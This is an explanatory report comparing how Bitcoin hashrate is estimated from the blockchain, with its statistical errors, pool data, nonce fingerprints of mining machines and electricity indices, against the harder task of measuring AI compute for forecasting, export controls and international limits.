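# Can global AI compute be estimated and monitored the way cryptocurrency hashrate is?

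## What are hashrate and AI compute?

A cryptocurrency's hashrate is the total number of hashes its miners attempt per second. AI compute is the computing capacity of the chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. Both depend on large buildings full of specialised hardware, use a great deal of electricity, and have grown very quickly. Anyone with an internet connection can estimate Bitcoin's hashrate to within a few percent from its public ledger, but AI has no such ledger, so analysts have to estimate its compute from company accounts, customs records, power use and satellite images.

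Much of the difference comes down to what a miner's machine does all day.

### How mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a bank. Thousands of computers around the world each hold a copy of the same ledger of payments, and the network adds new payments in batches, called blocks, about once every ten minutes. Without a bank, the network needs another way to decide who writes the next block and to stop cheats from rewriting old ones. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that set out the design, the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto proposed using proof of work for both. Under this rule, a block counts only if its maker has found a rare hash, and finding one takes a lot of computing.

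A hash function takes data of any length and returns a fixed-length number that looks random. Bitcoin uses a hash function called SHA-256. Adding one character to the input changes the whole hash. In an example from Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), "CCAF" gives a hash that starts with 17c791bb, while "CCAF!" gives one that starts with 55672c6a. The same input always gives the same hash, so anyone can check a result. But nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a hash to its input, or to design an input whose hash will have a particular property, so the only known practical option is to try inputs and check the results.

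A small version of the miner's task is to put a number after the word "blockchain", hash the result with SHA-256, and try new numbers until a hash begins with six zeros. Programmers write hashes in base 16, so each digit has a one in sixteen chance of being zero, and six leading zeros turn up about once in 16⁶, or 16.8 million, attempts. The actual number of attempts depends on luck. Counting up from "blockchain0", the first success is "blockchain10730895", after 10.7 million attempts. Seven zeros take 268 million attempts on average, but the first success is "blockchain934224174", after 934 million.

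Checking either answer takes a single hash. Someone who sees only the answer can also estimate how many attempts it took to find. Seven zeros suggest about 268 million attempts. That estimate can be far off for a single answer, and here it is off by a factor of three and a half, but the errors mostly average out over thousands of answers.

Bitcoin miners do the same with the block header, an 80-byte summary of the block. The Bitcoin developers' reference page *Block Chain* lists its six fields: a version number, the hash of the previous block's header, one hash that represents all the payments in the block, the time, the target, and the nonce. The nonce corresponds to the number on the end of "blockchain". Miners vary it to get a new hash on each attempt, and when they have used all 4.3 billion possible values, they change the time or the block's first transaction. The header's hash, read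 as a number, must not exceed the target, which is a more finely adjustable version of requiring a certain number of zeros at the start. Since every header contains the hash of the one before, changing an old payment invalidates all the later blocks. Anyone who tried this would have to redo the search for each of them while honest miners kept adding new ones.

Bitcoin's total computing power changes as miners join, leave and buy faster machines. If the target were fixed, blocks would arrive faster as computing power grew. So every 2,016 blocks, the software compares the time those blocks took with the intended two weeks and adjusts the target to match. This changes the difficulty, the public number that sets how many hash attempts a block takes on average. According to the *Block Chain* chapter of the Bitcoin developers' guide, difficulty can rise by at most 300% or fall by at most 75% in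 a single adjustment.

Bitcoin's difficulty last changed on 27 November 2026, rising by 7.61% to 145.09 trillion because blocks had been arriving slightly too fast, every 9 minutes and 18 seconds. These figures come from BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), which draws on the site's own copy of the ledger. At that difficulty, a block takes roughly 620 sextillion attempts (6.2 × 10²³). The site puts the average hashrate over the preceding two weeks at 1,038 exahashes per second, where an exahash is 10¹⁸ hashes. Calculating this requires only the difficulty and the time between blocks. Whoever finds a block collects fees plus 3.125 new bitcoins, worth about $187,000 at that day's price, which is why people fill warehouses with mining machines.

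A miner with a millionth of the hashrate would find a block, and earn that money, only about once every 19 years. Most miners therefore join a mining pool, a service that combines the work of many miners and shares out the rewards. The pool also uses proof of work to measure how much each member contributes. It sets every member a much easier target, and members send in the hashes that meet it, called shares. A member who sends in twice as many shares has done about twice as much hashing, with some variation due to luck. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that the four largest pools accounted for more than three quarters of Bitcoin's hashrate in the second half of 2024.

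According to the blockchain data company Coin Metrics (2019), Bitcoin miners first used the ordinary processors in home computers, then graphics chips, and then ASICs, which are chips built for one task. A Bitcoin ASIC computes SHA-256 hashes extremely fast and is useless for anything else.

### AI chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a data-centre processor made for AI work. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research institute Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese line. AI chips are less specialised than mining ASICs. A modern AI model consists mostly of a huge set of numbers, called parameters, and running the model means multiplying and adding those numbers in enormous batches. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another,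 so a chip that does thousands of them at once can run the model far faster than an ordinary processor.

The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second on floating-point numbers, which are a computer's version of scientific notation. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s, for a total of about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A chip's top speed depends on how many bits each number uses. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so anyone adding up different chips has to choose a number format first. Analysts often express the total as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a popular chip from 2022.

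AI chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by processing a vast amount of data and adjusting the model's parameters until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A training run has a beginning and an end, and analysts describe its size as a total number of operations (FLOP) rather than operations per second (FLOP/s). Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. The GPT-4 cluster would have needed about two years to do the same job, running nonstop at its full rated speed. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and the amount of computation grows with the number of users and the length of the answers.

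Few organisations can afford this on a large scale. An H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out, and the largest projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD sell chips to other companies; Microsoft, for example, buys from AMD. Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centres, where they use some of the capacity themselves and rent out the rest. So a chip's owner and user are often different companies. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) judges that the AI developer Anthropic is by far the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, and lists it among the customers who rent Google's TPUs. These cases are unusually well documented. For many data centres, as Epoch AI concedes, outsiders do not know for sure who is using the computers. Sales records can show who bought a chip, and perhaps where it went, but not what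 it is being used for.

### Made, installed, switched on, working

"How much AI compute is there?" can mean at least four things, and people slide between them all the time.

AI compute can mean the number of AI chips made. This is in principle the easiest count to attempt, because nearly all AI chips pass through the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC.

It can mean chips installed in a data centre. That number lags behind the first because someone has to build the chips into servers, ship the servers, and have a building ready for them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of estimated shipments, falls between the two. It is meant to count chips that have reached the customer and are ready to install, whether or not they are online yet. It does not subtract scrapped chips, though Epoch AI expects that to matter little while most of the stock is only a year or two old.

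Another measure is the number of chips switched on. A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and without enough electricity it stays in a warehouse. Outsiders can find it hard to tell how many chips are running, even at a well-known site. In early January 2026, You and colleagues thought it very likely that Amazon had acquired a million Trainium2 chips for its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon had also announced that a million were online, but the researchers could not confirm that all of them were running.

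The last meaning is useful work done. A chip that is on may be waiting for data, other chips, or customers. Epoch AI also warns that a chip's real performance can differ from its FLOP/s rating.

The gaps between chips delivered, installed, powered and used compound. In a hypothetical case, a company receives 100,000 chips, installs 80,000 in racks, and has power for 70,000 of those, which average 40% of their rated speed. Together they do the work of 28,000 chips running at full speed, so an estimate based on the sales count would be too high by a factor of about 3.6.

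Hashrate belongs to the fourth kind because it counts hash attempts that miners actually made. A mining machine that is still in its box or switched off adds nothing to it. CoinLab's *Bitcoin mining difficulty falls 9.13% to 134.8 trillion* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's difficulty fell by 9.13% in mid-November 2026, as miners switched off hardware while the price of bitcoin slid. The 7.61% rise followed two weeks later. Some of that swing will have been luck in the search, but the main change was in how many machines were running. The world's stock of them surely did not shrink by nearly a tenth and then grow most of the way back within a month.

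Most published AI compute figures count chips sold or installed, so they measure how much hardware exists, while hashrate measures how much computing is going on. The AI equivalent of hashrate would be the total number of operations per second that the world's AI chips are actually carrying out, and no public record gives that total.

### Who wants the count

Forecasters want an estimate of global AI compute because computing capacity limits how many experiments researchers can run and how large a model they can train and offer to the public. Epoch AI says the main purpose of its database is to help people understand AI progress and its effects on society. Governments want an estimate to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it is hard to judge whether the rules work without some idea of how many chips still get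 through. Several governments also attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. People who propose international limits on AI, such as a cap on training runs or a pause, need a count because a country is unlikely to hold back for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing so. Arms-control negotiators need a count of missiles for much the same reason. These groups need different levels of precision. A total that is off by a third may be good enough for a forecaster, but it could hide a very large breach of an international limit. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and a third of that is nearly seven million chips, dozens of times what xAI needed for Grok 4. Enforcing a limit therefore takes monitoring, meaning repeated observation that is good enough to notice a breach.

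## How is Bitcoin's hashrate calculated from the blockchain?

Every Bitcoin block records its difficulty and roughly when its miner found it. Anyone can therefore work out how many hashes a run of blocks should have taken and divide by the time the run took to estimate the hashrate in hashes per second.

### The formula

A SHA-256 hash is a number between zero and 2²⁵⁶, and for practical purposes every number in that range is equally likely. Bowden, Keeler and colleagues (2018), in *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain*, treat each attempt as an independent draw that succeeds if it lands below the target. With a target of L, the chance of success is L/2²⁵⁶, so a block takes 2²⁵⁶/L attempts on average. Bitcoin's easiest permitted target is almost exactly 2²²⁴, which works out at 2³² attempts per block, or about 4.3 billion. Difficulty is the number of times harder the current target is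 than that one. At difficulty D, then, a block takes about D × 2³² hashes, and if miners find n blocks in t seconds:

hashrate ≈ n × D × 2³² / t

Suppose the difficulty is 100 trillion, so a block takes about 4.3 × 10²³ hashes. If blocks arrive every 600 seconds, Bitcoin's target interval, miners are computing about 716 exahashes per second (EH/s). At that pace, they find 144 blocks a day. If they find 160 one day, the formula gives 160 × 10¹⁴ × 2³² / 86,400, or about 795 EH/s, an apparent 11% increase in the world's mining power.

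The jump may be pure luck. Even if every machine runs exactly as it did the day before, the number of blocks varies, because each hash has a tiny, independent chance of producing one. The count follows a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation is the square root of its average, or 12 blocks for an average of 144. A day with 160 blocks is 1.3 standard deviations above average, and luck alone produces 160 or more about one day in ten.

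Bitcoin Core, the network's main software, has a command that estimates the network's hashrate from the last 120 blocks, unless the user asks for a different number. *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?*, by the software engineer Jameson Lopp, explains that the software works out the expected number of hashes for each block separately and adds them up, so the method still works when the difficulty changes partway through.

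### Difficulty as a hashrate estimate

The two-week difficulty adjustment uses the same arithmetic. After every 2,016 blocks, the software multiplies the old difficulty by 1,209,600, the number of seconds in two weeks, and divides by the number of seconds the blocks took. Based on times from BTC Mining Markets, the 2,016 blocks up to 27 November 2026 took 13 days and 14 minutes, or 1,124,040 seconds. Dividing 1,209,600 by 1,124,040 gives 1.0761, so the difficulty rose by 7.61%.

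Applying the hashrate formula to those 2,016 blocks, with the old difficulty of 134.82 trillion, gives the 1,038 EH/s that the site reports. Multiplying the new difficulty, 145.09 trillion, by 2³² and dividing by 600 seconds gives the same answer, because the software sets the new difficulty so that the average hashrate of the past 2,016 blocks would produce one block every ten minutes. A newly set difficulty is therefore an average hashrate in other units, and every computer that checks the ledger has calculated it.

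But the difficulty is already out of date when it is set. If miners then switch on a warehouse full of machines, it will not change until the next adjustment, so an analyst who wants the current hashrate must also look at block times.

The new difficulty applies until about 11 December. The Taiwanese news outlet 品傳媒 also reports a seven-day average hashrate of 1,033 EH/s for 23 November, very close to the two-week figure, in *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). It cites an estimate from the analysis company Glassnode that the hashrate is about 8% lower than a year ago, the first annual fall since China banned mining in 2021.

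### Luck and lag

The formula is unreliable over very short periods. Lopp used different numbers of blocks to estimate the hashrate at one moment in spring 2023, when the real figure was around 350 EH/s. The latest block alone gave 4,470 EH/s, because it happened to arrive soon after the one before. The last five blocks gave 375 EH/s, the last hundred 332, and the last thousand 342.

Luck can also push the estimate down. On 26 November 2026, according to 品傳媒, no block arrived for 98 minutes and 19 seconds, the longest wait since July. An estimate from that one block would have put the hashrate at 98 EH/s, less than a tenth of its actual level. Chance alone could explain the gap. If blocks come every ten minutes on average, a wait that long should occur about once in 18,600 blocks, or about every four months.

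Longer windows reduce the error because lucky and unlucky blocks cancel out. The standard deviation of a count of n blocks is √n, which is 1/√n of the count. That is 8.3% for one day of blocks, 3.1% for a week and 2.2% for a full 2,016-block adjustment period. Halving the error takes four times as many blocks, and reducing it to 1% would take 10,000 blocks, or about ten weeks.

The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken once published a "true hashrate" with a 95% confidence range around each daily estimate. Lopp complains that the range spanned nearly 40% of the estimate. Daily data should give a range about that wide, because luck in finding blocks alone accounts for 16% either way, or 33% in total.

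The same arithmetic applies to the difficulty swing of November 2026. If two estimates over 2,016 blocks each have an error of 2.2%, the difference between them has an error of about 3.1%. The 9.13% fall was nearly three times that error, and the 7.61% rebound was nearly two and a half times. Both changes depend on the same slow fortnight, so they are not really separate evidence, but luck alone is a poor explanation for a fortnight that slow.

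Two smaller errors come from how the formula handles time. The first is an upward bias, which the developers zawy and sipa worked through in *Correcting the error in getnetworkhashrateps* (2025). Because the usual calculation starts and ends its window exactly on a block, it overestimates the hashrate by a factor of n/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of blocks. The bias is 11% for ten blocks, 0.7% for a day and 0.1% for a week.

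The other error comes from miners' clocks. The network rejects a block whose timestamp is more than two hours in the future or earlier than the median of the previous 11, but the time can be wrong within those limits. Bowden and colleagues found that 13,618 of the first 500,000 blocks had a timestamp earlier than the previous block's, which is impossible if both clocks are right. Most of these backward jumps were under 25 minutes. These errors hardly matter over a long window, because the calculation uses only the times at its two ends. A two-hour error at one end would shift a weekly estimate by 1.2% and a daily one by 8%.

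A long window works best when the hashrate is constant. The formula gives an average over the window, so its answer applies to the midpoint, as zawy points out. A seven-day estimate describes the network of three and a half days ago, and a ten-week estimate the network of five weeks ago. Lopp's estimate from 10,000 blocks in spring 2023 was only 322 EH/s, because it included weeks when miners had fewer machines running. When miners are switching machines off, a long average would instead be too high. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports such a fall in difficulty, of about 20%, from a record 155.97 trillion in October 2025 to 124.93 trillion in mid-June 2026.

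### Checking the estimate against mining pools

Measuring the real error requires another source for the true hashrate, and mining pools have something close to one. A pool counts the shares its members submit, which are far more numerous than blocks. After a million shares, the random error in the pool's estimate of its own hashrate is only about 0.1%. Many pools publish this estimate. Braiins, which is also a pool, had collected other pools' figures every few minutes for a couple of years, and it gave Lopp the full data set.

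In *Hunting the Real Bitcoin Network Hashrate*, Lopp added up the pools' figures, matched the totals to block numbers, and compared them with blockchain estimates over windows of up to 2,000 blocks. The totals for the first year or so looked badly wrong, probably because Braiins was not yet collecting from every pool, so Lopp left them out and had less than a year of data, from 2022 and 2023.

The table compares Lopp's average errors with those that luck alone should produce. In a bell-shaped distribution, the average error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so luck alone should produce an average error of about 0.8/√n.

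| Window | Blocks | Average error from luck alone | Average error Lopp found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Core's default | 120 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| One day | 144 | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Three days | 432 | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Seven days | 1,008 | 2.5% | 3.8% |

Over windows of about a day, the measured error almost exactly matches the error expected from chance. This would be unlikely if the formula were wrong or if the pools' numbers fluctuated randomly. Over a week, however, the measured error is 50% larger than expected from chance, so something else must be contributing.

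Lag explains part of the gap. In Lopp's data, the average error was lowest, at 3.8%, for windows of about 1,100 to 1,150 blocks, and it began to rise again beyond about 1,200. But steady growth doesn't seem to account for much of the gap. The hashrate roughly doubled during 2023, from 253 EH/s to 501 EH/s, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Smooth growth at that pace is about 0.2% a day, which would put a seven-day average less than 1% below the current hashrate.

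If the hashrate grows smoothly by a fraction g per block, the lag error for a window of n blocks is about gn/2, and the combined squared error is 1/n + (gn/2)². With the hashrate doubling in a year, this error is smallest at roughly 2,250 blocks, about twice Lopp's best window. The most likely reason for the difference is that the real hashrate also rises and falls within a few weeks, as miners switch machines on and off. Faults in the pools' figures could also contribute, and Lopp's data are not enough to separate the two causes.

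The pools' figures are suspect because a pool can publish any number and outsiders cannot check it. If one pool passes its members' work on to another, both may also count it. Lopp assumed that pools do not share hashrate this way, but Cambridge Judge Business School reports signs that some apparently independent pools get their block templates, the outlines that their members try to complete, from another provider.

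Lopp also dropped the first year of data because it disagreed with the blockchain estimates, and kept the rest because it agreed with them. That was a sensible way to spot missing pools, but it meant the baseline was not fully independent of the estimates it was meant to test. A constant overcount of a few percent could easily have gone unnoticed. In spring 2023, the pools' own figures added up to 362 EH/s, while Lopp's thousand-block estimates ranged from 340 to 350 EH/s. We can't tell from those figures alone which was closer to the true hashrate.

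It is fair to describe the weekly estimate as accurate to within a few percent, but the evidence rules out large random errors better than it rules out a constant bias. The formula leaves little room for a large bias. It misses the work behind valid blocks that the network discards when two miners find a block at nearly the same time, but this is rare because blocks are about ten minutes apart.

Lopp also blended estimates from ten different windows to improve on the simple weekly average, and reduced the average error to 3.4%. I don't expect that gain to last, because much of it came from discarding short-window estimates that were lower than the long-window one. Lopp explained in the talk *Hunting for Bitcoin's real hashrate* that the hashrate generally trended upward, so an estimate that went down was almost always wrong. In the first half of 2026, the same rule would have discarded the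 correct estimates.

Pools could make their hashrate figures checkable. Ozisik, Bissias and Levine (2017), in *Estimation of Miner Hash Rates and Consensus on Blockchains*, proposed that miners regularly publish the block header that produced their lowest hash since their last report. Almost none of these hashes would be low enough to make a block, but a very low hash is still evidence of many attempts, and anyone could verify the hash with a single calculation. A pool could hide some of its hashrate by withholding its lowest hashes, but it would have to be very lucky to claim hashes it had not made.

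A pool with a tenth of the network's hashrate finds about 14 blocks a day, enough to estimate its daily hashrate to within about 27%. If it sent ten reports for every block the network found, it would send 1,440 a day, and the error would drop to about 2.6%. Ozisik and colleagues estimated that such reports from all active miners would add only about 0.03 kilobytes per second to Bitcoin's network traffic.

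### What the hashrate leaves out

In June 2025 a sharp drop in the one-day hashrate led to claims that mines in Iran had gone offline. According to TheEnergyMag (2025), the drop was more likely a mixture of statistical noise and American miners switching off during high summer electricity demand. Some of the drop was clearly real, since the site expected the next adjustment to cut difficulty by nearly 8%. The blockchain total doesn't show where the drop happened, but figures for individual pools gave a better clue. The steepest drop was at Foundry USA, an American pool that has to comply with sanctions and is therefore unlikely to have many Iranian members.

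Analysts can usually tell which mining pool found a block, but the blockchain does not record whose machine computed the winning hash. A pool may combine machines from many companies and countries, and its members can switch to another pool almost instantly.

The hashrate does not include idle machines either. Miners often switch off when electricity is expensive or the grid is short of power. The firms in Cambridge Judge Business School's survey reported cutting their electricity use by 888 GWh this way in 2023, about as much as 100 megawatts of mining machines would use running all year. A government could learn very little from the hashrate about how much mining hardware its country has or how quickly the owners could turn idle machines back on.

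The total hashrate also doesn't show which hardware miners use, although prices and efficiency figures allow a good guess. A hashrate of 1,038 EH/s could come from about 4.4 million machines as fast as Bitmain's modern Antminer S21 Pro, or from twice as many machines at half the speed. Cambridge Judge Business School had to survey miners to find out what hardware they were using and where. Its survey reached 49 firms, which together had nearly 48% of the hashrate.

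## How do analysts infer which machines are mining and how much electricity they use?

Cambridge's survey missed about half of Bitcoin's hashrate, so analysts also try to infer which machines are running from indirect evidence. In one method, nonce analysis, they look for traces that mining chips leave in the blockchain. In another, they list the machines on the market and work out which would make money. They use both methods to estimate how much energy the world's miners use per hash.

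### From hashes to watts

Manufacturers rate a mining machine in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy it needs for a trillion hashes. A lower rating means a more efficient machine. A watt is one joule per second and an exahash is a million terahashes, so a network running at 1 EH/s and 1 J/TH draws one megawatt. At 700 EH/s and 22.5 J/TH, it draws 15,750 megawatts, or 15.75 gigawatts (GW). Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it uses 138 terawatt-hours (TWh).

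If the average machine used 30 J/TH instead, the same hashrate would take 184 TWh. Since the hashrate is known to within a few percent, most of the uncertainty comes from the machines' efficiency, which has also changed a great deal. CoinDesk's *Bitmain's S19 Bitcoin Miners Account for Bulk of Network Hashrate* (2023) gives a nonce-based estimate that the network average fell from 89.3 J/TH in July 2018 to 33.6 J/TH in June 2023.

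### Stripes in the nonces

Every nonce is equally likely to produce a winning hash. If miners tried them all equally often, a plot of the winning nonces over time would look like random noise.

In Bitcoin's first years, the winning nonces, the numbers miners vary to find a valid block, were low far more often than chance would predict. Home computers counted up from zero, and blocks were so easy to find that they usually succeeded long before the end of the range. According to Coin Metrics' *The Signal and the Nonce* (2019), the researcher Sergio Lerner used this pattern to try to identify Nakamoto's own coins. The pattern disappeared when miners moved to graphics chips, which try many nonces in parallel.

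A stranger pattern began around block 400,000, near the start of 2016. Winning nonces became scarce in four bands of the range, which appear as pale stripes on a plot. Nobody seems to have noticed them until January 2019, when a Twitter user posted a chart. *The Mystery Of The Bitcoin Nonce Pattern*, from the research arm of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, suggested that the cause might be AsicBoost, a shortcut that lets a miner reuse part of the work from one hash in another. BitMEX could not confirm this.

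Helmy (2020), writing with Coin Metrics in *The Signal and the Nonce Redux*, found that the timing doesn't fit that explanation. A change to Bitcoin in August 2017 made the hidden form of AsicBoost practically useless, and the first public firmware for the open form came out only in October 2018, yet the stripes continued in between. Helmy instead linked them to two lines of machines from the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain, the Antminer S7 and S9. Wide stripes appeared in late 2015, just as buyers received the first S7s. They narrowed in late 2016, when the S9 overtook the S7, and faded as the S17 replaced the S9.

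Matching dates alone would be weak evidence, because a lot was changing in mining at the time. But the stripes were also much clearer in the blocks of pools that Bitmain owned or had invested in, which probably had more Bitmain machines. BitMEX had also found the same stripes in Bitcoin Cash, a separate currency that the same machines can mine. Coin Metrics found signs of specialised hardware in the nonces of Monero and Ethereum.

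Skipping part of the range barely disadvantages a miner, since every hash has the same chance of winning. The machine runs out of nonces sooner and needs a new header. An S9 computes 11.5 trillion hashes per second, enough to go through all 4.3 billion nonces for about 2,700 headers. If it skipped a quarter of the nonces, it would need about 3,600 headers per second. Helmy thinks the gaps were probably an unintended result of how Bitmain optimised its chips.

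### From stripes to shares

Suppose one model never tries a certain quarter of the nonce range, while all other machines use the whole range evenly. Without that model, 25% of winning nonces would fall in that quarter. Over a month of blocks, only 15% do. All of these must come from the other machines, which put a quarter of their winners there, so the other machines have 15/25, or 60%, of the hashrate. The model that skips the quarter has the remaining 40%. In general:

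model's share = 1 − (fraction of winning nonces in the band) / (width of the band)

Thirty days contain about 4,320 blocks, so chance alone gives the 15% a standard deviation of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 4,320), or 0.54 percentage points. Dividing by the width of the band makes this four times larger, so the estimated share is 40% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. With a single day of blocks, the standard deviation would be 12 points, which is presumably why Coin Metrics' *Hardware Hash Rate* series for the S7 and S9 use 30-day windows.

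A rare model is hard to detect because its effect on the count is smaller than the random variation. With 2% of the hashrate, the same model would reduce the expected number of winners in its band from 1,080 to 1,058, but chance alone shifts that number by about 28 in either direction. Detecting a model with a 1% share at two standard deviations would take about 120,000 blocks, or more than two years, and its owners might well have replaced it by then. Estimates are also less precise when the band is narrow. If the model skipped only 5% of the range, the error in a month's estimate of a small share would be 6.6 percentage points.

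In *The Half-Time Show* (2020), Helmy used the stripes to estimate that S7s and related machines peaked at about 61% of the hashrate in May 2016, and that S9s peaked at about 78% in May 2018 and fell to 32% by May 2020. S9 output dropped from about 52 EH/s in August 2019 to 21 in February 2020, then rose to 37 in May. At 11.5 trillion hashes per second each, that rise represents about 1.4 million old machines being switched back on within three months. Used S9s cost between $20 and $80 at the time, compared with about $3,000 new, so running them could still be profitable where electricity was cheap.

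The figure for May was probably already out of date. If 37 EH/s was 32% of the total, the whole network was running at about 116 EH/s. But Coin Metrics put it at about 82 EH/s after 11 May, when a scheduled halving of the block reward cut miners' income. The nonce estimate was probably an average over several weeks, most of them before the halving.

Errors can come from the method's assumptions as well as from luck. Helmy's method assumes that S7s and S9s never use their missing bands and that all other machines search evenly. If, in the example above, another model had 20% of the hashrate and put 20% of its winners in the band instead of 25%, the estimate for the first model would be four points too high. That is almost twice the sampling error, and collecting more blocks would not reduce it.

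Noise can also give an estimated share to a model that nobody is using. If a model has no hashrate, its estimated share will be negative about half the time by chance. Helmy corrected any share outside the range from 0 to 100%. If that means turning negative shares into zeros, the estimate for an absent model in the example above would still average about 1%. Helmy's chart has a small bump for the S9 in 2015, before its release, and Helmy suggested that the cause was either noise or tests of experimental hardware. A review of energy research, *Promoting Rigour in Blockchains Energy & Environmental Footprint Research* (2022), concluded that the method considerably overestimated the S7's share.

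### Fingerprints for newer machines

By 2020, the bold stripes had almost disappeared. Coin Metrics' *The Signal & The Nonce*, a 2023 study that Helmy co-wrote, extended the idea to every major mining machine by combining the blockchain's nonce patterns with data from real machines. Analysts who know how each model searches the nonce range can look for the mix of models that best matches the winning nonces.

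They have to estimate all the shares together. Suppose model A skips the first quarter of the range, model B skips the second, and other machines search evenly. In the blockchain, 16.7% of winning nonces fall in the first quarter and 23.3% in the second. Using the formula above on each band separately gives A 33% and B 7%. But a machine that skips one quarter puts a third of its winners in each of the others, so B adds extra nonces to A's band and A adds extra to B's. Writing a, b and c for the shares of A, B and the other machines gives three equations:

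b/3 + c/4 = 0.167

a/3 + c/4 = 0.233

a + b + c = 1

The solution is 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% for the rest. Real fingerprints are messier, and two models that search in nearly the same way are hard to tell apart. Analysts can be fairly certain of their combined share without knowing how much belongs to each model.

CoinDesk reports that the study put the Antminer S19j Pro at 34.3% of the hashrate in June 2023, the S19 at 28.1% and the S19 XP at 13.7%. These three Bitmain models made up about 76% in total. The M50, a newer machine from MicroBT, was too rare to detect. According to passages quoted in No BS Bitcoin's *Tracing ASIC Fingerprints to Reshape Our Understanding of Bitcoin Mining*, the S9 had only recently fallen below the detection threshold, seven years after its release. The much newer S17 had declined quickly, which the study attributed to a faulty control board.

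The study also estimated electronic waste by assuming that once a model had passed its peak hashrate, every further drop came from machines going offline for good. Applying this assumption in February 2020 would have counted 31 EH/s of S9s as permanently offline, but about half of that hashrate had returned by May.

Coin Metrics says its method is far more accurate than earlier research, but some oddities remain. The Mining Pod's *How Much Energy Bitcoin Actually Uses* (2023), an interview with Helmy, discusses why some models show up before their release date. Manufacturers might have been testing or using machines before selling them, or the fit might have misidentified some machines.

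A later update, *Q1 2025 Bitcoin Data Special* (Ved, 2025), estimated that Bitmain's machines had between 59% and 76% of the hashrate, depending on how Coin Metrics processed the data and how many models it covered. Luck in finding blocks could hardly produce a 17-point gap, so the uncertainty clearly comes more from the choice of models and the processing.

The effect on the electricity estimate is smaller. Suppose analysts cannot identify the machines behind 17% of the hashrate, and those machines could use either 20 or 30 J/TH. The difference changes the network average by only 1.7 J/TH, less than a tenth if all other machines use 20. Nonce analysis can therefore give a decent estimate of electricity use even when it leaves uncertain who made some of the machines.

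### Inferring the machines from profits

The best-known electricity estimate, the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, doesn't use nonces. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance launched it in 2019. The index's *Methodology* starts from a list of more than 100 mining machines and assumes that miners run only those that earn at least the cost of their electricity, at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour.

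In late November 2026, for example, a block took about 620 billion terahashes and paid about $187,000 in new bitcoins, so a million terahashes earned about 30 cents. At Cambridge's electricity price, 30 cents buys six kilowatt-hours, or 21.6 million joules. Ignoring the small income from fees, a machine could cover its electricity bill only if it used 21.6 J/TH or less. If the price of bitcoin doubled, the limit would double to about 43 J/TH, and many older machines would be worth switching back on. Miners take time to react, so the index uses a 14-day average of this limit.

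The index then makes three estimates. The lower bound assumes that everyone uses the most efficient machine available, and the upper bound assumes that everyone uses the least efficient one that is still profitable. The best guess assumes a mix, with more weight on newer models. A model has full weight in its first year, then loses a fifth of its original weight each year until it drops out after five years.

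Each estimate also accounts for cooling and other overheads using power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Cambridge assumes a PUE of 1.01 for the lower bound, 1.10 for the best guess and 1.20 for the upper bound.

Suppose the hashrate is 1,000 EH/s and only two models are profitable: a new one at 15 J/TH and one in its fourth year at 20 J/TH. Their weights are 1 and 0.4, so the weighted average is 16.4 J/TH.

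| Estimate | Average efficiency | PUE | Power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 15 J/TH | 1.01 | 15.2 GW | 133 TWh |
| Best guess | 16.4 J/TH | 1.10 | 18.1 GW | 158 TWh |
| Upper bound | 20 J/TH | 1.20 | 24.0 GW | 210 TWh |

Cambridge calls both bounds hypothetical. Manufacturers could not supply everyone with the best machine at once, and large miners compete for the newest hardware. The upper bound also depends on the electricity price. *State of the Network's Q4 2023 Mining Data Special* (Merritt and Waters, 2023) mentions that the company Bitfarms had secured power in Argentina for 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a machine using 51 J/TH would have covered its electricity cost in November 2026, but Cambridge would exclude it from the upper bound.

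### The 2023 revision

At first, Cambridge's best guess gave every profitable model an equal share of the hashrate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Change Log* records that the centre added Coin Metrics' estimates of the S7 and S9 shares in July 2021 and removed them in May 2022. By then, Cambridge suspected that the nonce data overstated how many old machines were still running. It went back to equal shares but with a five-year age limit.

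One problem with equal shares of hashrate is that they imply about 12 S9s for every S19 XP, because an S19 XP is about 12 times as fast. Equal shares also made the model too sensitive to rises in mining profitability. Neumueller (2023) explains in *Bitcoin electricity consumption* that when profits jumped in December 2017, the model's assumed mix of machines was mostly Antminer S1s and S3s from 2013 and 2014.

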